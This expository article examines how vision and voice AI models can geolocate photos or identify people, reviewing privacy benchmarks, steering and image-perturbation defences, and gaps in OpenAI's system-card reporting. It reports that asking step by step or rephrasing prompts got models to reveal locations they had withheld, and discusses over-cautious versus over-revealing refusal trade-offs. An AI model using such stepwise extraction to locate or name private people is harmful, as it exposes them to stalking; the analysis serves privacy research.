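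A second option is to refuse when the picture shows a private person or a home. An assistant following this rule would refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. A photo of a tourist at a landmark shows a private person, but its location reveals little that is sensitive. A photo taken from a bedroom window may show no person and nothing that looks like a home, yet its location could reveal where someone lives.

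The assistant could also ask why the user wants to know. This offers little protection by itself because a stalker can lie, though it might make a curious user stop and think. The pattern of requests is better evidence than the stated reason. If a user claims to be planning a holiday but uploads thirty pictures of the same woman, the company has grounds to step in.

### Can a model judge what a picture should reveal?

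The legal and information scholar Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it, an idea she calls contextual integrity. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 1,200 real photographs in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* Annotators labeled each photograph according to whether a model should give the exact location, only the country or city, or nothing useful. The researchers then asked each model where the photograph was taken and compared the precision of its answer with the label. The table shows percentages for a plain question.

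| Model | Too precise | Not precise enough | Right level | Too precise when it should have withheld the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6 | 7.1 | 45.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6 | 6.9 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| o3 | 38.9 | 11.4 | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 | 39.2 | 49.3 | 20.4 |

None of these models did well. Withholding the location was correct for about 40% of the pictures, so a program that refused every request would have scored about 40%. The best model scored less than ten percentage points higher.

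GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar overall accuracy but made opposite mistakes. Which is preferable depends on how bad each mistake is. Let k be the harm of an answer that is too precise, relative to one that isn't precise enough. The two models do equally badly when

47.6k + 7.1 = 11.5k + 39.2

which gives k ≈ 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4's caution is therefore better if the two mistakes are equally bad, and much better if revealing too much is worse.

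But the researchers deliberately chose sensitive pictures. Suppose instead that 90% of the pictures people upload allow an exact answer, 5% allow only a city and 5% allow nothing. If each model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate wherever that mistake is possible, k would have to exceed about nine to favor Claude. Helping a stalker is surely more than nine times as bad as disappointing a tourist, but most overly precise answers don't go to stalkers, so their average harm is much harder to judge.

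Most models revealed more when asked in steps. When the researchers asked for the country first, then the city and so on, o3 gave the exact location of 97.2% of the pictures whose owners probably hadn't meant to share it, up from 34.7%. When they hid the instructions in a second image, as an attacker might, the figure fell to 16.8%. This suggests that training made o3 better at recognizing attacks than sensitive pictures. GPT-5 gave the exact location more than 90% of the time with either method, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 6.8% of the time.

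The labels also have limits. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of the pictures, but they were following the researchers' guidelines, and nobody asked the people in the photographs. The guidelines call for withholding the location of political protests, which is sensible for the protesters but unhelpful to a journalist checking whether a protest took place. Only about 2.5% of the pictures, roughly 30, fell into the private-space categories, so the benchmark provides little evidence about homes, the most worrying case.

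The successors to these 2025 models may behave differently. In the GeoGuessr test by Mao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was apparently much less likely to refuse than GPT-5.2, the reverse of the pattern above. A game doesn't involve a stranger's photograph, but the contrast shows how much refusals can vary with the version and the wording. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's current models apply the company's rule against giving out a private person's home address when the address comes from a picture.

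### Teaching a model to hold back

Models seem better at choosing the right level of location detail from a list than at giving it in their own answers. GPT-5 chose correctly 64.7% of the time when the prompt included guidelines, but only 45.3% of its own answers gave the right level. Three worked examples with similar pictures also made it less likely to reveal too much.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found the same gap inside four small open models. Their method works in two steps:

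1. They take the model's internal state h just before it answers and compute a score, u = (h − h̄) · a, where h̄ is the average state and a is a direction that separates sensitive pictures from harmless ones. Two thresholds turn u into one of the three levels.
2. If the score calls for withholding the location, they add a vector to the model's internal state that pushes the answer toward less detail. If it allows an exact answer, they push the other way. For the middle level they do nothing.

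The table compares this "steering" with other methods on Llama 3.2 11B, again in percentages.

| Method | Too precise | Not precise enough | Right level | Too precise when it should have withheld the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7 | 20.6 | 38.7 | 83.7 |
| Written privacy policy in the prompt | 23.9 | 40.7 | 35.4 | 57.1 |
| Steering | 28.0 | 17.7 | 54.3 | 53.1 |
| Retraining on examples | 12.3 | 27.2 | 60.5 | 26.5 |

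The written policy mostly made the model vaguer about everything. Steering reduced both kinds of error, but the model still revealed too much about more than half of the pictures whose location it should have withheld. Retraining protected people better, but it can damage other skills. Another of the models answered 43.9% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly after retraining, compared with 75.0% with steering.

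The test used only 243 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. All these safeguards also depend on whoever runs the model, so a stalker with a private copy of an open model can leave them out.

### Altering the picture

Photographers can try to protect a picture before posting it. Liu, Jia and colleagues, in *GeoShield*, make small changes to the pixels to mislead a model about the location, much as PrivMark does for personal traits. Methods of this kind typically look for a change δ that moves the encoder's output E as far as possible from the original,

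maximize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, with no pixel changing by more than ε,

where x is the picture and ε is small enough that people hardly notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *GeoCloak* (2026) has an agent alter clues at the edges of a scene while keeping its meaning.

A convincing test of such a defense would use pictures that a social network has compressed and a model that played no part in designing the defense. Attackers can also use a diffusion model to clean up an altered image. Changes to visible clues should survive compression better, but they make the picture less faithful to the scene. Neither approach protects pictures that are already online or that somebody else posts.

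TechRadar's more modest advice is to remove the stored location data, blur house numbers and license plates, check reflections, and wait before posting. Removing the data is worth doing because it can contain exact coordinates, but o3 could locate photographs without it. Blurring a sign removes one of the best clues, though models can sometimes find the right area without any text. Waiting takes little effort and protects someone's current whereabouts however good the model is, but it doesn't protect the location of a home, which stays the same.

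### What the law says about a guessed location

The European Union's GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person and explicitly mentions location data. It makes no exception for a location that a model inferred from a photograph. Stricter rules may apply if the place is a clinic or a mosque, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact count as sensitive data. A photograph of an empty beach is usually not personal data, unless its location reveals something about the photographer.

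Luo and colleagues took their 564-meter threshold from California's privacy law, which treats a location that precise as sensitive only if the data are "derived from a device". Lawmakers probably had satellite positioning in mind. A phone picture arguably also comes from a device, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. The law also excludes much publicly available information, but California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference drawn from public information can still be personal information if a business uses it to profile someone.

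The California law applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover a man who asks an assistant where his former partner lives. Stalking and harassment laws may cover him, but usually only once he has begun to follow or threaten her.

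## Are the new probes good enough, and are they still published?

OpenAI's probes are good enough to show that safety training changes how a model responds to a request. They are much weaker evidence of how often a stranger could use the model to learn someone's name or address. OpenAI has published less of this evidence over time. Since July 2025, the vision sections of several of its system cards have reported scores for hateful, violent and sexual content, but not for person identification, ungrounded inference or geolocation.

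### What a refusal rate leaves out

A test can measure what a model is able to do, how often it refuses, or how much harm results. Most published scores for faces and voices measure only how often the model refuses.

Suppose people make N requests for the names of strangers in photographs. The model refuses a share r of them, and when it answers, it is right with probability a. The number of strangers it correctly names is

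N × (1 − r) × a

If an older model refuses 95% of 10,000 requests and is right 10% of the time when it answers, it answers 500 and correctly names 50 people. If its successor refuses 97% and is right 60% of the time when it answers, it answers 300 and correctly names 180. A system card would show the refusal rate improving from 0.95 to 0.97, even though the number of strangers identified has more than tripled. Wrong names, which can also do harm, would fall from 450 to 120.

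These numbers are invented, but refusals have hidden a model's ability in practice. When Luo and colleagues changed the prompt, GPT-4o gave answers for most of the phone pictures it had declined to locate.

A developer can measure the ability itself by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI already does this for some of the risks it considers most severe. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions training a "helpful-only" model to find out how much the system could contribute to dangers such as biological weapons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from such a version in two biology tests. OpenAI could use the same method to measure how well a model recognizes volunteers' faces.

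Harm is harder to measure because it depends on what people ask and what they do with the answers. OpenAI has a method that covers part of this, which it calls deployment simulation. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it worked as follows:

1. OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data for improving its models.
2. It replaced the last answer in each conversation with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that release.
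3. An automatic system labeled the new answers for violations of OpenAI's policies.

The result is an estimate of how often violations happen in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI expected about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers to break its rules on harassment. A similar estimate for "who is this?" would be more useful to the public than any refusal rate, because it would show how often users get a name. But OpenAI excluded multimodal conversations from the simulation, so the estimates don't cover photographs. Including them would not be enough, because the labeling system would also have to work out whether the person in a picture was a private individual.

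### How many prompts, and who wrote them?

OpenAI usually doesn't disclose how many prompts a score is based on, but readers can sometimes work it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card give 11 scores for extremist content in text conversations. Each is 1.000, 0.981, 0.962, 0.943 or 0.925, which are the scores a model would get for zero to four failures on 53 prompts. The test therefore probably has 53 prompts, so a drop from 1.000 to 0.925 would mean four bad answers.

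Other tests are larger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.999 on hateful content with image input, which means it failed at least once and the test had at least 667 graded answers. Scores reported to three decimal places can therefore be based on very different amounts of evidence.

In a few cases OpenAI does give the number of tests. ChatGPT agent passed 10 out of 10 manual tests of whether it would refuse to make important decisions, such as those about housing or jobs, from highly sensitive personal data. This is weak evidence, because a model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten tests about 6% of the time. Readers can see this because OpenAI printed "10 / 10" instead of "1.00".

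OpenAI also writes the rules, chooses the prompts, trains the model, supplies the graders and decides which results to publish. This can produce misleading comparisons even without bad faith. OpenAI built many of its current tests around requests that earlier models handled badly, which favors newer models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all requests but share only half of those failures. If a developer builds a test from the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 50%, although they are equally safe overall.

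OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were expected to score lower on one set of jailbreaks because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. The same test has two features that would improve the probes for faces and voices. Half of its prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so a high score can't come only from training against the same attacker. OpenAI also reported 95% confidence intervals.

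Another test in that card shows a better way to report adversarial requests. An attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. Someone trying to identify a woman in a photograph can crop it, rephrase the question or start a new chat, so the score after 10 or 50 attempts would be more relevant than a single refusal rate. Plain requests are still useful for testing how the model responds to an ordinary user who is curious.

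### What did OpenAI report about GPT-Live?

OpenAI built new tests for the GPT-Live voice models it launched in July 2026. One set used recordings that users had agreed to share, after OpenAI removed personal details. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them into speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are safer.

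| Category | AVM, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | AVM, synthetic speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
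| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The biggest improvement on the recordings from real users was in illicit behavior, where the share of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 3%. The smaller model for free users improved even more in that category, from 40% to 6%. These gains are large, but OpenAI chose cases that the older voice models had handled badly. OpenAI also let GPT-Live hand difficult questions to a text model during the tests, so some of the improvement may come from the text model.

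The score for emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to the assistant, by contrast fell on the recordings from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI says this decline is not statistically significant. If we treat the two models' results as independent, a difference of 0.06 at these levels becomes significant at the usual 5% threshold with about 270 prompts per model, so the test probably used fewer prompts than that, or at least not many more.

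A change can also be real without being statistically significant. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from an improvement of one point to a decline of 13. On synthetic speech, the score for emotional reliance rose by 19 points. OpenAI suggests that real users' conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. If so, the clean synthetic prompts understate this risk.

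Neither test fully reproduces a conversation with a person. The model received the synthetic prompts as audio, but a machine spoke them. OpenAI transcribed the recordings of real users before generating the answers, and does not make clear whether the model also received the sound. If it received only the transcript, that test could not show how GPT-Live responds to crying, shouting or a second voice in the room.

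All eight categories concern the content of the conversation. "Personal data" comes closest to the privacy harms of voice models, but the card doesn't specify whether that covers requests to identify a speaker. A reply that imitated the user's voice could pass every category if its words were harmless.

OpenAI examined voices through red teaming instead, and the card has no figures for impersonation, speaker identification or the inference of sensitive traits. OpenAI used the early findings to decide where to focus its safety work, and it lists sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm as examples of its priorities.

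OpenAI describes voice cloning in GPT-Live as "policy-compliant by default", which is encouraging, but red teaming can easily miss a rare failure. If the model copied its user's voice in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who held 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of never hearing it. OpenAI could have supported its claim by publishing how many conversations it checked and in how many the voice changed.

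OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for a newer model, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores may not apply to the voice people hear now.

### What do later cards score for images?

OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported scores for person identification and ungrounded inference. Three months later, the ChatGPT agent card introduced a new set of image tests, in which a forbidden request combines text with a picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported results from the same tests and included scores for GPT-5. The table shows what the vision sections of these later cards cover.

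| Model | Card | What the image tests score | Range of scores | Person identification, ungrounded inference or geolocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Hate, extremism, illicit behavior, attack planning, self-harm, erotic content | 0.979–0.995 | Not scored |
| GPT-5 Thinking | November 2025, in the GPT-5.1 card | The same six | 0.976–1.000 | Not scored |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | The same six | 0.936–1.000 | Not scored |
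| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Hate, extremism, self-harm, erotic content | 0.969–0.990 | Not scored |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | The same four | 0.975–0.999 | Not scored |

OpenAI reused the ChatGPT agent tests for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported that the model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its decline in the hate category was not statistically significant.

These scores would reveal problems in the areas they cover, such as a model starting to write hateful captions for pictures. The addendum for GPT-5.1 Thinking reported that the score on self-harm prompts with images had fallen from 0.976 to 0.936, and OpenAI said it was working on improvements.

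A high content score doesn't mean that a model protects people's privacy. GPT-5 Thinking scored at least 0.976 in every category of OpenAI's image tests, which cover content such as hateful or erotic material but not the disclosure of locations. When Yang, Mendes and colleagues asked GPT-5 where photographs were taken, it revealed too much for 83.5% of the pictures whose location it should have withheld.

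The text tests in these cards have changed too. The cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.1 gave scores for personal data, but the main content tables for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 have no such category. In a separate test with tasks that invade someone's privacy, ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of the time. OpenAI's rule for the agent went beyond naming faces and barred it from searching online for, or inferring, personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. That could cover tracing a stranger from a photograph, but OpenAI did not describe the test tasks or say how many there were.

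Even the remaining scores are difficult to follow from card to card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and prompts change, and that older scores may not be comparable with newer ones. For GPT-6 Astra, it also renamed the measure from "not unsafe" to "safe completion".

### Why did the scores disappear?

A missing score doesn't show that OpenAI stopped testing. Its red teamers examined geolocation in GPT-4o, for example, but the system card reported no result. The change has two plausible explanations, with different implications.

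OpenAI may have stopped publishing its test of whether models refuse to name people because it considers the problem largely solved. The refusal rate for plain requests had reached 1.0 for o1, o3 and o4-mini, so repeating the test would have taught readers little. OpenAI has dropped other tests for this reason. In the ChatGPT agent card, it announced that it would soon stop publishing its standard test of forbidden content because recent models were nearly perfect on it. It later retired two prompt injection tests as well.

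This doesn't explain the whole change, because models could still improve on the adversarial face tests, especially o4-mini. OpenAI replaced its standard test of forbidden text with a harder one, but it did not publish a harder identification test in these vision sections. It kept publishing image tests of hateful and erotic content, though its models score about 0.98 on them. Geolocation couldn't have been solved in this sense, since OpenAI had not published a rule for when a model should refuse.

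A shift of attention to larger risks fits the evidence better. In the GPT-5.6 card, the vision section is less than a page long, while the part on severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, runs from page 32 to at least page 79. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks. If a company has to choose, it should test whether its model can help build a weapon before it tests whether the model can name a passer-by.

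But OpenAI could have published a few more numbers without making that choice. It had already built the tests of identification and ungrounded inference for o3, and repeating them would presumably take very few resources compared with that jailbreak search. Without new scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 is better or worse than o3 at refusing to name strangers. OpenAI's rules may also have changed since 2025, so the old refusal rates might no longer measure the behavior it wants.

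Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI withheld specific prompt injection attacks to avoid guiding future attackers. The exact wording of a prompt that gets a model to name a stranger should be withheld for the same reason. The number of prompts and the number of correct names don't offer that guidance, although a very high number of correct names could attract people who want to misuse the model.

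### Can readers compare developers?

The cards make it hard to compare companies because developers choose different rules and report results differently. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 9.6% worse than its predecessor on "image-to-text safety", an automated measure of whether answers to image prompts follow Google's policies. Google was candid to publish this, but the figure is a relative change in a single score, so a reader can't convert it into a refusal rate for person identification or compare it with OpenAI's 0.95 for o3.

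In 2024, Anthropic published the standing instructions for its Claude apps, including one to respond as if Claude were "completely face blind". The instruction doesn't show how often Claude follows it, but it gives outside researchers a clear standard to test against.

Refusal rates matter less for open models from companies such as Alibaba, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. For those models, it is more important to measure how well they recognize people after a modest amount of extra training. Such training made Qwen2.5-Omni far better at comparing speakers.

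Outside researchers can test models from several companies on the same questions, as Yang, Mendes and colleagues did with photo locations, so their comparisons are more useful than comparisons between system cards.

### What do outside tests still miss?

Independent studies now cover each of the main harms, but none provides a full replacement for a developer's own tests.

| Harm | OpenAI's published test | Outside tests | What they leave open |
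|---|---|---|---|
| Voice imitation | GPT-4o, 2024 | Défossez and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | How often GPT-Live copies its user |
| Speaker identification | GPT-4o, 2024 | He and colleagues; Thebaud and colleagues | Whether newer assistants can recognize private people |
| Person identification | o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | How well commercial models compare faces |
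| Ungrounded inference | o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Liu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | How people use the guesses |
| Geolocation | GPT-4V, 2023 | Luo and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | How often 2026 models can locate a home |

Outsiders will have difficulty closing some of these gaps. A university can't test a commercial model with its refusals removed unless the company provides access. Face dataset licenses can prevent researchers from uploading the pictures to a company's servers. A developer may also replace a model before the results of an academic study on it appear. Developers have none of these problems with their own models, although they still need people's consent to use their faces and voices.

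Video is a larger gap. At GPT-Live's launch, ChatGPT still used the older turn-based models for voice conversations with video or screen sharing, according to the technology news site Thurrott (2026). The GPT-Live scores therefore don't cover what happened when someone pointed a phone camera at a stranger and asked about them aloud, and neither do OpenAI's image tests, which use text and pictures.

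A test on single pictures may underestimate what a model can do with video. A few seconds of video can include a face from several angles, a name badge that is readable in only one frame, and a friend calling out "Anna!", and a model could combine all three. Researchers could measure how much the extra frames and the sound each contribute by filming volunteers in staged scenes and comparing the model's answers when it gets one frame, the silent video, and the video with sound.

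Always-on devices present a different problem, because the probes described so far begin with a request. If smart glasses automatically displayed a name beside each face, the wearer wouldn't ask "who is this?" and the model would have no question to refuse. Even if the glasses revealed a name they should have withheld in only 0.5% of cases, a wearer who saw 200 strangers a day would expose one person a day on average. A useful score would be the number of people identified per hour of use, counted separately for those who had agreed to it and those who hadn't.

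Agents that keep working after the user has left also need longer tests. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer and browser. Such an agent might at first refuse to name someone from a photograph, then find the name an hour later while checking where the picture came from. A test that stops after the first answer would count this as a successful refusal.
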